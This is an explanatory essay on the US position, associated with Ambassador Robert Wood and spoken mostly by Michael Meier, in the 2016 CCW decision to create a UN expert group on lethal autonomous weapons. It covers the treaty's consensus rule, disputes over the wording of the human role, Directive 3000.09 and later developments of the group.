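# Robert Wood, the United States and the 2016 decision to create the UN expert group on autonomous weapons

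## The treaty, the expert group and the American delegation

On 16 December 2016, the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed in Geneva to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The United States, whose disarmament ambassador in Geneva was Robert Wood, reportedly backed the group on the condition that creating it would not predetermine the outcome of its work, such as a ban.

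LAWS had no agreed definition. *Humanitarian arms control regimes*, a 2016 survey by Davis, Boulanin and colleagues for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the common description of them as weapons that could select and attack targets, including people, without a human operator's direct involvement. Some missile defences and loitering munitions can already do this once someone switches them on. The Geneva talks had set those aside to concentrate on more advanced systems that nobody had yet built.

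### How the treaty works

The CCW dates from 1980. Its bans and restrictions are in separate protocols under a general convention, which is why diplomats call it a framework or umbrella treaty. Of the original three protocols, Protocol I prohibits weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, Protocol II regulates landmines and booby traps, and Protocol III limits incendiary weapons. States later added Protocol IV, against blinding laser weapons, and Protocol V, on unexploded munitions left behind by war. In December 2016 the treaty had 123 High Contracting Parties, its term for member states, but not all of them had joined every protocol, and a new protocol binds only the states that accept it.

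About every five years the parties hold a Review Conference, where they can start work on new protocols. They decide by consensus, so any one of the 123 parties can block a proposal by objecting. The rule also applies to procedure. Reaching Critical Will (2025), the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, describes past CCW meetings at which some states held up debate by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure.

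The threat of a veto is often enough to weaken a text. Two cases from the December 2016 conference, neither about autonomy, show this. Germany proposed an expert group on the harm that explosive weapons do in densely populated areas. The parties agreed to discuss something similar in 2017, but only after removing both "explosive weapons" and "populated areas" from the mandate, the agreed text that fixes what a group may discuss, for how long, and what it must deliver. On incendiary weapons, at least 20 states wanted to revisit Protocol III, while Canada, France, Russia and the United States thought wider membership and better compliance would be enough. The parties condemned the weapons' use and added an agenda item for the following November. Davis and colleagues note that the agenda item was the first time since 1980 that the parties had set aside time for the subject.

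Creating the GGE on autonomous weapons also required that no country object. Russia had argued that formal talks were premature, but Abramson (2017) reported in *Talks to Explore ‘Killer Robots’ Ban* that Russia did not block consensus in the end, which allowed the group to be created.

### From informal meetings to an expert group

CCW states had already discussed LAWS at week-long informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban, counted 87 countries at the 2014 meeting, 90 in 2015 and 94 in April 2016, including 82 parties to the treaty. The meetings were purely exploratory. Delegations exchanged views, outside specialists gave presentations, and the chair wrote a report. The 2016 meeting differed only in that states could also agree, by consensus, on recommendations to the Review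 Conference.

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) of this kind is open to every party, and civil society groups can attend, though the name suggests a small panel of specialists. Unlike the informal talks, it works under a mandate that the parties have adopted and must report to them. For this group, the parties also scheduled two weeks of meetings in 2017, compared with one week a year for the informal talks.

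The record of earlier GGEs appealed to supporters of a ban. Article 36's *States to start formal talks on killer robots in 2017* (2016), which the British campaign group published on the day of the decision, states that earlier GGEs in the CCW had led to the negotiation of new, legally binding protocols. Human Rights Watch (2016) had told a preparatory meeting in August that it hoped the treaty was "moving from talk to action". Governments that doubted the need for new law could see the same history as a reason for caution. In April, China and Russia had expressed the strongest doubts about whether a GGE was the right format.

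The campaigners' welcome was qualified. Under the April recommendations, the group would only explore and agree on possible recommendations on "options", which Acheson (2016), in *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons*, called unambitious. Human Rights Watch said more bluntly that everyone already knew the options and could write them down in an hour or two.

Article 36 named no precedent, but campaigners often cite Protocol IV, in which states banned blinding lasers before armies had brought them into general use. China's position paper for the 2016 conference also pointed to that protocol as a model. States adopted it in Vienna in October 1995. (Davis and colleagues date it to 1996, perhaps because the Review Conference that adopted it ran on into that year.) A group of governmental experts did meet beforehand, in 1994 and early 1995, but its job was to prepare the whole of the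 treaty's first Review Conference, and it gave most of its attention to landmines. Blinding lasers never had their own expert group. The case shows that the CCW can ban a weapon early, but it is weak evidence that setting up a dedicated GGE tends to produce a ban.

Protocol V fits the campaigners' claim better. The parties created a GGE on explosive remnants of war at the end of 2001, told it a year later to negotiate an instrument, and adopted the protocol in November 2003. Even here, the group could not negotiate until the parties decided by consensus to let it.

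CCW experts worked for years on a protocol on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over an area, but the parties failed to agree on it in 2011. None of the CCW's five protocols covers the weapon. The United States had wanted an agreement, and in a statement archived with the *Opening Statement at the 14th Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, American diplomats called the protocol "an essential and achievable goal" that would immediately prohibit more than two million American cluster munitions. States that wanted a complete ban had already concluded their own treaty outside the CCW, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions.

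Judging by this record, a GGE made a protocol more likely without committing anyone to it. A party that disliked the idea could object when the parties decided whether to negotiate, and again when they had a text to adopt. The most likely reason a government would still care about the wording of the first mandate is that refusing gets harder over time. A state that has accepted a group whose stated purpose is a ban will find it awkward to argue later that a ban was never the point. If it blocks the text anyway, the others may take the work elsewhere, as they did with cluster munitions.

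### Wood's office and Meier's role

Wood's formal title was US Permanent Representative to the Conference on Disarmament. The Senate confirmed him in July 2014. He was a career diplomat who had worked in government since 1988. He had been the State Department's deputy spokesman and then second in command at American missions in Vienna and Brussels.

The Conference on Disarmament is a standing negotiating body of 65 member states, separate from the CCW, though both meet in Geneva. The Conference and its predecessors negotiated treaties including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Wood also handled biological weapons issues and sat on the commission that oversees New START, the nuclear arms treaty with Russia. The U.S. Delegation to the Conference on Disarmament, a permanent staff of eight officers and two others, listed similar duties on its website: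 the Conference itself, the biological weapons treaty, and a large part in meetings on nuclear non-proliferation and in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. It did not list the CCW, although it posted American statements on LAWS on the same site. Wood was thus the senior American disarmament diplomat in Geneva, where the LAWS talks took place, and autonomous weapons were one of many issues he handled.

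Michael Meier, a State Department lawyer, usually spoke for the United States on autonomous weapons. He gave the American statement to the parties' annual meeting in November 2014, published as *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2014). He opened for the delegation at the informal meeting of April 2015, in *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* (2015), and again a year later, in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016). Wood's rank as ambassador is not evidence that he personally drafted or delivered a given statement, and the best-known American sentences on LAWS from this period are Meier's.

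### American policy in 2016

Meier had to explain the policy in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that a person has selected. Designers must build both so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

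Most of the rest is procedure. Semi-autonomous weapons go through the ordinary approval process. So do autonomous weapons under human supervision, as long as they defend a manned base, ship or vehicle against sudden or overwhelming attack and do not select humans as targets. The ordinary process also covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic attack, against equipment. Any other autonomous weapon, such as one meant to find and kill enemy soldiers, needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, both before formal development and before it enters service. These officials must check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that testing is realistic, that safeguards limit the consequences of a loss of control, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.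 If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive all of this except the legal review.

The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human to approve every attack, though people have often misread it in both ways. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that the directive forbids no category of autonomous weapon and that the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in Pentagon policy. Meier made much the same point to the April 2016 meeting, telling delegates that the directive "neither encourages nor prohibits the development of future systems" and that it established no American position on whether anyone should develop LAWS. Abramson later applied Meier's phrase "neither encourages nor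 prohibits" to US policy as a whole, which stretches his words a little but not unfairly.

Meier also said that the talks concerned future weapons, and that LAWS did not include remotely piloted aircraft, homing torpedoes, or defensive systems such as Patriot and Aegis. A system could therefore count as autonomous under the Pentagon's directive and still fall outside what the Americans had come to Geneva to discuss.

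The sharpest disagreement over wording was about the human role. Article 36 wanted the talks to focus on "meaningful human control". States would work out what that required and then prohibit, in binding law, any weapon that fell short. Meier objected that the term was subjective and hard to understand. His more substantial argument was that people shape what a weapon does when they design it, test it, train its operators and decide where to use it, so a standard covering only the moment of attack would leave out much of the human contribution. The Americans therefore preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". The plural "levels" fits the American view, recorded by Acheson, that no single standard of human control could suit every weapon.

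The argument about design and training is reasonable, though someone who favours "control" could accept it and ask for control at each of those stages. The complaint about subjectivity is weaker because it also applies to the American phrase. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive leaves unclear what an "appropriate level" is and who decides. In practice, the two sides used their phrases for different purposes. "Meaningful human control" was a candidate for the threshold in a treaty that would make weapons on the wrong side of it illegal everywhere, whereas "appropriate levels" came from an internal policy under which American officials judged American weapons case by case. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 text, keeps the human judgment clause almost word for word. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered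 another update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, but no new version was publicly known by early December 2026.

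## How the US position changed during 2016

During 2016 the United States changed its position on the format of the Geneva talks, but there is no record that it changed its view of what they should lead to. In April it did not block a recommendation that the Review Conference could set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). At the start of September it called a formal group premature, and in December it accepted one.

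From the beginning, American officials had been wary of discussing what the talks might produce. After the first informal meeting, in May 2014, Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch welcomed the attention to meaningful human control as a step toward bringing autonomous weapons under the treaty. A US official disagreed in an e-mail to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group: "It is premature to consider where the discussions may be leading."

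### April: understanding before outcomes

Meier made a fuller version of this argument in the delegation's opening statement on 11 April 2016. He said delegations still disagreed about what they were discussing. Some treated LAWS as nearly synonymous with artificial intelligence, meaning machines that could teach themselves, while others used the term so broadly that it covered simple computer-aided weapons already in service. He thought the talks needed a clearer shared idea of their scope but not yet a definition. In the meantime, he wanted states to keep "increasing our understanding about LAWS rather than trying to decide possible outcomes".

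He proposed one outcome, that the Review Conference start work on a non-binding document about how states should review new weapons. It would set out policy, technical, legal and operational best practices for any state that chose to develop LAWS or other advanced weapons. Meier called this an interim step within a wider mandate on LAWS, and said the document would not endorse developing them. The idea dated back at least 17 months, to November 2014, when Meier told the parties' annual meeting that the United States hoped for an agreed text of this kind by the 2016 Review Conference.

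The delegation gave more detail over the next three days. On 12 April it explained "appropriate levels of human judgment" in a three-page statement. On 13 April it said that a weapons review meant more than a lawyer's check, and that for weapons with autonomous functions it was especially important to consider whether they were predictable and reliable enough. On 14 April it affirmed its commitment to human rights in the use of any weapon, but also asked others to keep ethical considerations separate from legal requirements. Under that distinction, the ethical objections that supporters of a ban relied on heavily would not by themselves make a weapon unlawful.

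The Americans also thought a ban might mean losing some benefits. In *Report on Activities*, an account of the April meeting written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Wareham (2016) records that they spoke favourably of autonomy because it could make weapons more precise and reduce civilian casualties.

Most states that spoke in the opening debate explicitly supported a GGE, and according to Wareham none spoke against it, so the United States had not objected in open session. The main negotiations took place off the record, in three rounds of informal consultations during which the chair, Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany, went through four drafts. He declared the last one adopted at about ten to six on Friday 15 April.

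Joining that consensus did not commit the United States to supporting a GGE, because the agreed text said only that the Review Conference "may decide to establish" one. Russia immediately took advantage of this wording, saying that agreement on the recommendations would "not prejudge the results" of the December conference and that more formal talks were premature.

### September: a formal group is "premature"

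The United States made the same argument at the preparatory committee, which met from 31 August to 2 September to prepare for the December conference. Biontino presented the recommendation there on 1 September. Roele (2016), in *From killer robots to incendiary weapons*, a report for Reaching Critical Will, lists 30 participants that explicitly endorsed it: 27 states, the European Union, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch. The American delegates supported more talks on LAWS but thought the subject needed further informal discussion before a formal group took it up.

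Roele's list suggests that few states shared that position. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Israel, Japan and South Korea all endorsed the GGE, as did China, despite its doubts in April about the format. Russia expressed caution in terms similar to those of the United States. India backed "continued consideration" of LAWS but stopped short of asking for a GGE.

Several endorsers did not want a ban. In April Britain had said it was too soon to ban something nobody could define, France had called discussion of a preventive ban premature, and Canada and Israel had also declined to support one. These governments evidently thought they could join a formal group without accepting the campaigners' goal. If they were right, the United States worried too much about formality, at least insofar as it feared being drawn into a treaty.

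The US position in September was more restrictive than anything Meier said in April. He had asked then for the Review Conference to adopt an "overall mandate on LAWS", and in that speech he did not object to a formal group working under it. The United States did not break a promise, however, since it had made none.

### December: the acceptance and the missing words

The United States spoke at least three times in the first two days of the December conference. The log for the UN's audio recording, *5th Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2016), shows the American delegate speaking for three minutes and 28 seconds from 12:52 on 12 December, during the general exchange of views. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Fifth CCW Review Conference* (2016) lists two more American speeches from the next day, one in Main Committee I, which reviewed the existing treaty, and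 one in Main Committee II, which handled proposals for new protocols and heard Biontino's report on LAWS.

These records do not show who spoke for the United States. The UN log gives only the names of countries. Reaching Critical Will names the Australian, German and Swedish speakers in the general exchange but lists the American each time only as "Mr.", which could mean Wood, Meier or any other man on the delegation. The US delegation's web page of CCW statements, as archived on 24 January 2017, has the April statements on LAWS but none from December. Its only item by Wood is about chemical and biological terrorism. These records are therefore not enough to attribute any quotation about the GGE to Wood.

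The United States clearly accepted the group, because one objection would have stopped it. Davis and colleagues also report that every party except Russia welcomed the April recommendations. But Acheson (2016), in *The evolutionary imperative of the CCW*, writes that on the opening day a few states were willing to take part in future discussions but hesitant to endorse a GGE, apparently because they were worried about where the talks might lead. Acheson does not name them. The description fits the American position of September very well, but it may not refer to the American speech. Davis and colleagues may have been describing the end of the week, when any hesitant states other than Russia had changed their minds.

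After the conference, the American law and policy forum Just Security grouped the United States with Russia among the countries that had mostly been reluctant to agree to more than further discussion. Neither this analysis nor the accounts by Acheson and by Davis and colleagues mention an American condition, so the evidence for the condition is weaker than the evidence for the acceptance. The condition is still quite credible, because it is almost exactly what American officials had been saying since May 2014.

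### What the condition meant

The United States insisted that the group's creation must not prejudge the result. This condition neither committed it to negotiating a ban nor formally excluded one. A government that wanted to exclude a ban could have asked for a mandate confined to other subjects. Human Rights Watch (2015) had already complained that a small number of states favoured a mandate solely on transparency and legal weapons reviews. The condition also left room for results short of a treaty, such as a political declaration, a code of conduct or the document that Meier had proposed.

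Campaigners openly voiced the expectations that the United States wanted to avoid. On 12 December Human Rights Watch (2016) told the conference that a GGE would create "the expectation of a concrete outcome". Four days later Human Rights Watch (2016) said that the decision "could set the course toward a ban", while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* (2016) welcomed it as another step towards prohibition. If anyone later cited US consent as acceptance of a ban, the United States could point to the condition and reply that it had agreed only to talks.

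Similar language in the April recommendations was useful to ban supporters. States agreed to continue the work "while not prejudging discussions in other fora", which protected anyone who might want to pursue a treaty outside the CCW. Russia's April remark was about whether to create a group at all, whereas the American condition was about what a group would produce once it existed.

Leaving every outcome open, though, suited states content with existing law better than states that wanted a ban, because under the consensus rule a failure to agree left the law as it was. Acheson (2016), in *Melting down humanity*, expressed the campaigners' frustration after the session of 13 December, writing that most countries clearly supported more discussion, "but to what end?"

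Ban supporters had more to lose from the veto than the United States did, because it could block the ban that was their whole purpose in the talks. Pakistan or Russia could just as easily block a document on weapons reviews, but the United States would then lose only a voluntary guide.

### Whether the weapons-review proposal favoured an outcome

Meier had urged delegates not to decide outcomes, but in the same speech he proposed one, specifying its legal status, its contents and when work on it should begin. The contents also presupposed that developing LAWS would remain legal, since guidance for states that "decide to develop LAWS" would otherwise be useless.

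A review also cannot settle whether the law should change, which is what supporters of a ban were asking. It only assesses whether a particular weapon complies with existing law. Zambia made a similar point in April when it said that a ban had to be considered because reviews were not sufficient.

Other governments had practical doubts. China saw some value in reviews but was unimpressed by them as "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms", and asked whether states had reviewed biological and cyber weapons before using them. India asked how often the states that conduct reviews had rejected a weapon. It accepted a reference to reviews in the April recommendations, but asked for the qualification "in the context of LAWS". Article 36 (2016) noted in a briefing paper for the April meeting that civil society groups and a few states questioned whether better national reviews were the right focus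 at that stage.

The dispute resumed in September over the conference's draft final declaration. Pakistan thought the language on reviews was unnecessary, arguing that the CCW was about collective responsibility, whereas reviews were commitments by individual states. Russia agreed. India added that states had no uniform practice and could keep parts of their reviews confidential, and China thought the draft gave the subject too much prominence. The United States, Britain and Sweden defended the language, with support from the ICRC, which called reviews a "logical and necessary element" of carrying out the treaty.

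Meier himself had supplied much of the best reply, which was that the document would be an interim step that states would write while the wider talks continued. Because it would not be binding, it could not legally block a later protocol. Armed forces also need to review new weapons whatever happens to LAWS. Even Human Rights Watch had acknowledged in 2015 that reviews could be a useful part of a broader mandate.

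Other countries were also interested in similar ideas. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Canada held a side event on legal weapons reviews during the December conference. In April, the Netherlands had suggested a guide to best practices, giving meaningful human control over the deployment of autonomous weapons as an example. A guide could therefore have included the standard that campaigners wanted in a treaty, although only as advice.

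The US preference for a non-binding text also had a legal background. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to review new weapons. The United States is not bound by it, as its diplomats later restated in the GGE, and regards such reviews as good practice, not as a requirement of customary law. A binding CCW document would have created an obligation that the United States did not accept.

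This reply rebuts the charge that the proposal ruled out a ban, but it does not show that the United States was indifferent between outcomes. American diplomats wanted a modest, voluntary result soon and were in no hurry for anything larger. Because there were only a week or two of meetings a year, drafting a guide would have taken time from discussion of a treaty. Governments that opposed new law could then have cited the finished guide as a reason to stop there. It is unknown whether the Americans intended this, but in practice they were stricter about other countries' preferred results than about their own.

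### Why the United States dropped its objection

In September, American diplomats said they were resisting a formal group because the subject needed more informal discussion. No comparable statement explains why they stopped resisting. The parties held no further meeting of experts on LAWS that autumn, so the additional discussion had not taken place by December. Something else must have changed, but the available explanations are inferences of varying quality.

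Pressure from Congress is one possible explanation. On 8 December nine Democratic members of the House, led by Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, wrote to Secretary of State John Kerry and Secretary of Defense Ash Carter. Abramson reported that they wanted "a preemptive prohibition on the development, production, and use of fully autonomous weapons". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Making the Case for Action* names the other eight as Barbara Lee, Chris Van Hollen, Alan Grayson, Mark Pocan, John Conyers, John Lewis, Raul Grijalva and Maxine Waters. The nine proposed a new CCW protocol requiring meaningful human control over the selection and engagement of targets in each individual attack. Meier had criticised the term "meaningful human control" in April.

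The letter probably had little effect on the decision. The nine representatives sent it on a Thursday, and the conference opened the following Monday. They belonged to the minority party in a House of 435 members, and they asked for a ban, which the administration did not support before or after the letter. Abramson mentions both the letter and the American policy but does not claim that one influenced the other. The letter does show that the American position had critics at home who wanted the GGE to produce a definite result.

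The United States gave up very little by accepting the mandate because, as Just Security pointed out, the text could have referred to negotiating an instrument and did not. This seems a more natural explanation for the change, but it does not easily account for the timing, since the Americans had known the central wording since April and still objected in September. The group's meeting time was still undecided. Wareham reported wide support in April for about six weeks of meetings over 2017 and 2018. The parties settled on two weeks in 2017, with nothing promised beyond that. A shorter trial may have been easier for the United States to accept, though there is no evidence that the Americans asked for it.

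The Americans also kept their language on weapons reviews. In paragraph 12 of the final declaration, printed in the UN's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the parties said they were determined to "urge and support" states that did not yet review new weapons to begin doing so. This was a modest American success given the opposition in September, although the paragraph covers only legal reviews, not the technical and operational guidance that Meier had wanted. The language might have been part of a bargain over the GGE, but none of the accounts of the conference describes one, and Britain and Sweden had wanted the same language while supporting the GGE all along.

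The most likely explanation is that objecting had become riskier by December. The preparatory committee was not taking a final decision, so the United States could call the group premature with almost no consequences. In December the same objection would have been a veto, opposed by most US allies and supported by at most Russia. It might also have pushed the subject out of the CCW. Mexico had said in April that negotiations on a ban need not take place there, and Wareham wrote in a report for the campaign that talks elsewhere were one option if the Review Conference failed to continue the work in a substantial way. American diplomats had repeatedly described the CCW as the right place for LAWS, and in a forum without the consensus rule they would have had no veto over the result. By accepting a two-week group while stating that it prejudged nothing, the United States kept the talks in the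 CCW.

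## What the conference decided and who shaped it

CCW states agreed on most of the group's mandate in April 2016, eight months before they created the group. On 16 December they decided on the chair, the dates and the length of the meetings. For the rest they referred to the April recommendations (CCW/CONF.V/2), so most of the evidence about who shaped the mandate comes from April.

### The April recommendations

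Biontino drafted the recommendations during the April meeting. The fullest account of how their wording changed is Jeangène Vilmer's *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016). He took part in the meeting, had earlier written about LAWS for France's policy planning staff, and thought a preventive ban unrealistic.

Biontino's first draft called the CCW "the appropriate forum" for LAWS. Algeria, Austria, Brazil, Cuba, Ecuador, Mexico and New Zealand asked for "an appropriate forum" to avoid ruling out others. The draft also referred to a "common understanding" that such weapons did not yet exist, which Pakistan disputed. Some states, including China, wanted to define autonomy before discussing anything else, while others were happy to leave definitions until later. They compromised on a provisional working definition.

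Biontino proposed a new phrase, "appropriate human involvement", to describe the human role. According to Wareham, he told the closing session that it represented a "rapprochement" between meaningful human control and appropriate human judgment. That overstated the agreement, because the agreed sentence says only that "views on" appropriate human involvement are of critical importance and need further consideration. A government could accept that sentence whatever its own view was.

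The recommendations gave the future group two main tasks. It should identify the characteristics of LAWS and work out a working definition, and it should consider how international law applies to them, particularly international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. Davis and colleagues list the other topics:

- human rights law, where applicable
- legal and political responsibility
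- ethical and moral questions
- regional and global security, and the threshold for armed conflict
- arms races
- proliferation, including to and by non-state groups
- risks from cyber operations

Almost any concern a delegation had raised since 2014 would fit on this list, but the list contains no guidance on what states should do about such concerns. Article 36 was wary of the emphasis on definitions and warned that advances in technology could quickly make a definition based on technical features outdated.

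### What Decision 1 says

At the Review Conference, Main Committee II took up the recommendations on 13 December and met until 15 December under Tudor Ulianovschi of Moldova. The plenary approved the committee's report on 16 December and adopted the final declaration, which contains Decision 1. The conference's president was Tehmina Janjua of Pakistan, whose government had been the first to call for a ban and wanted much more than this noncommittal mandate.

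Decision 1 calls the group "open-ended", which refers to its membership, not its duration or possible conclusions. The decision also turned the April recommendations, which had only advised the conference, into instructions for the group. The group was to meet for ten days in 2017 under Amandeep Singh Gill, India's disarmament ambassador, "adhering to the agreed recommendations", and then submit a report "consistent with those recommendations" to the parties' annual meeting.

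The group's subject was "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", in the context of the treaty's objectives and purposes. This wording predated the recommendations and appeared, according to UNODA, in the mandate that the parties wrote in 2015 for the April meeting. The wording let states discuss the technology without conceding that anyone possessed such weapons, and the word "emerging" gave governments a reason to keep existing systems out of the talks.

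The most important words for the outcome are in the April text, quoted the following month in the Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Arms Debate Set for Next Step* (2016): the group would "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". It could therefore advise the parties but not decide for them. Because the recommendations were only "possible", the group might make none. The text names no particular option, so the group could recommend anything from a ban to more meetings.

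Decision 1 does not require the group to negotiate, but the group can recommend that the parties begin negotiations. Such a recommendation would need consensus in the group, and any party could still veto the later steps. Just Security's *CCW Review Conference* contrasted this mandate with the much stronger one that led to Protocol V, which allowed experts to negotiate.

The group's first session would take place from 24 to 28 April 2017 if all the financial conditions were met by 1 March, and otherwise from 21 to 25 August. The second was set for 13 to 17 November. Some states were behind on their payments under the treaty, and in the same UN document the parties promised to deal with outstanding contributions promptly. Just Security put the cost of the two weeks at roughly $277,000. The annual meeting would open on 22 November, five days after the second session ended, which left almost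 no time to finish the report if the group could not agree on it during the session.

### Where the other states stood

Russia came closest to stopping the decision. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Moving forward in 2016* describes it as the only country that explicitly said no to formal talks. Russia expressed "major doubts" throughout the year, arguing that states had no agreed definition of LAWS. Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, went to Moscow at the end of September to argue against Russia's position. Jeangène Vilmer reported that month that Russia wanted only "discussion" and did not rule out withdrawing if the process became too formal, that is, if states began negotiating a somewhat binding instrument.

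On the last day, Russia allowed the decision to go ahead. Just Security writes that it "abstained", which can only mean that it did not object, since the parties took no vote. None of the published accounts explains why. The weak mandate probably helped, because Russia could accept the group and still refuse every later step towards a treaty.

In April China said that it was not satisfied with the recommendations but could live with them. In December it surprised many observers with a position paper in which it questioned whether existing international law was adequate for LAWS and supported a legally binding instrument. No other permanent member of the UN Security Council had said that new law was needed. Campaigners welcomed the paper but rightly did not count China among the supporters of a ban. According to Davis and colleagues' summary, China wanted an instrument on issues relating to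 the *use* of LAWS. Its model was the protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits use and transfer, whereas Human Rights Watch also wanted a ban on development and production. A rule confined to use could leave China free to develop the weapons.

Argentina, Panama and Peru joined the call for a ban on the conference's opening day, and Guatemala and Venezuela also joined that week. This brought the total to 19 states, up from nine at the start of the year. Three of the 19 were not parties to the CCW. Egypt had signed the treaty but not ratified it, while Ghana and Zimbabwe were outside it and attended as observers. Just Security counted 16 parties among the supporters, about 13 per cent of the membership, and noted that 12 of them were in Latin America. Even under majority voting, the ban's declared supporters would have been far short of the numbers they needed, so the veto was not the only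 obstacle.

The EU supported a GGE and had modest aims for it. The European Union's *Fifth Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2016), its statement to Main Committee II on 13 December, asked the group to concentrate on a working definition and the application of international law. The EU wanted the group to deal with emerging weapons, not existing ones, and to avoid hampering civilian research in robotics. It said that "without prejudice to its outcome" the work could lead towards best practices and policy guidelines, including on legal weapons reviews. This was very close to the position of the United States, which also declined to prejudge the result and had a similar kind of result in mind.

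### Whether a stronger mandate was possible

Campaigners were pleased to have a formal group but disappointed by almost everything else about it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called two weeks of meetings "the bare minimum required to demonstrate credible progress". This was a concession, because on the Monday of the same week Human Rights Watch, one of the coalition's founders, had told delegates that a credible commitment meant three to four weeks in 2017, and that anything less would probably "doom the talks to unsatisfactory progress".

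Human Rights Watch also wanted a different kind of group. Goose, in *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and Incendiary Weapons*, had proposed at the preparatory committee that states spend four weeks in 2017 preparing for negotiations, begin them in 2018 and finish within one or two years. The parties adopted no such schedule. Acheson (2016), in *Need more than “slow but steady” when lives are at stake*, concluded that states had taken "the most minimal steps possible" on every issue before the conference.

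A stronger text, however, might have produced no group at all. According to Just Security, even this mandate was in doubt until Friday afternoon, mainly because of Russia. If Russia hesitated over a group that could only discuss options, it probably would not have accepted one meant to prepare a treaty. I think a mandate to negotiate would have failed, or at least nobody has identified a party that could have changed Russia's mind.

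The reply is weaker on meeting time, because Russia objected to the group's formality, which two more weeks of discussion would not have increased. Money may have mattered more. At the rate Just Security gives, four weeks would have cost more than half a million dollars, and the parties were not sure they could pay for the first session in April. Campaigners could fairly answer that this was a small sum for 123 governments, and that their delay in paying it was a sign of how little urgency they felt.

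### How much the United States shaped the text

Every party in the room could have blocked the decision, so the United States' power to do so is a weak test of its influence. A better test is whether the mandate would have been worded differently without US involvement.

The April text matches American wishes only in part. Meier had asked states to build understanding before deciding on outcomes, and the word "options" suited that well. "Appropriate human involvement" keeps the adjective from the American phrase and uses neither "meaningful" nor "control". But Meier had also said that a definition could wait, and the group's tasks included producing a working definition. His main proposal, a non-binding document on weapons reviews, is missing from the tasks listed by Wareham and by Davis and colleagues, although the recommendations do refer to reviews. The Americans would presumably have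 included the proposal if they could have dictated the text.

Jeangène Vilmer and Wareham attribute specific changes of wording to countries other than the United States, including the seven states that wanted "an appropriate forum" and India, which qualified the reference to weapons reviews. UN Geneva's log of the closing session, *Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016), does not list the United States among the speakers. China, India, Cuba and Russia all spoke before or around the adoption of the text.

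The EU also wanted the open wording, and Russia needed it more than the United States did, since by December the United States supported the group and Russia was still resisting it. Even if the United States had never stated its condition, the phrase about "possible recommendations on options" would most likely have stayed the same.

The Americans may still have influenced Biontino's first draft without requesting any specific wording. A chair who needs consensus drafts with the likely objections in mind, and after three years of meetings Biontino knew what the Americans would refuse. Russia, China and several other countries may have influenced the draft in the same way, and there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

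Private bargaining is even harder to assess. Biontino's off-the-record consultations in April took more than four hours. On the final afternoon, the official recording stopped for 34 minutes, and the states adopted the recommendations about 15 minutes after it resumed. The UN log for the last morning of the December conference lists one American speech of about a minute, directly before a Russian one, but not its subject or the speaker's name. American diplomats may have helped to persuade Russia, but there is no published account of them doing so.

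If there was a private bargain, it was most likely about the length of the meetings, the main point that the April text had left open. The United States had a motive to keep them short, but so did Russia and anyone worried about the cost.

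## What became of the US condition after 2016

For several years the United States kept roughly to its original condition and refused to settle the purpose of the talks. By November 2026 it was asking the CCW parties to decide in advance that any agreement on LAWS would be non-binding, which would also prejudge the outcome, in the direction the United States preferred.

### A late start and an early refusal

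The GGE began work almost a year after the parties created it. Unpaid contributions put its April 2017 session in doubt and also led to the cancellation of the August one. Campaigners singled out Brazil for its arrears. The GGE met only once that year, for five days from 13 November, and agreed on little beyond meeting again for two weeks in 2018. The delay was financial, so it is not evidence about the American condition.

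The condition first mattered in April 2018, when a growing number of states wanted the group to move towards a treaty. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots listed Britain, France, Israel, Russia and the United States as having explicitly refused at that session to negotiate new law. The United States had just submitted a paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomy in weapons, which expanded its earlier claim that more precise weapons could spare civilians.

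This refusal was consistent with the US position 16 months earlier, in 2016, when it accepted a group without accepting a treaty. The condition did not oblige the United States to stay neutral once the discussion started, and a government that thinks autonomous weapons may save lives has an obvious reason to argue against banning them.

In August 2018 the group agreed on ten "possible guiding principles", and in 2019 it added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction. The parties endorsed all eleven in November 2019. Under the principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to LAWS, people remain responsible because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and states must determine whether a new weapon would be lawful. This last requirement was close to the legal part of the weapons reviews that Meier had promoted.

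States affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so a text that every party had accepted now contained language very like the American condition. The principles mostly restate existing law, so both governments that wanted a ban and those that wanted nothing new could easily endorse them.

### From "form must follow function" to a code of conduct

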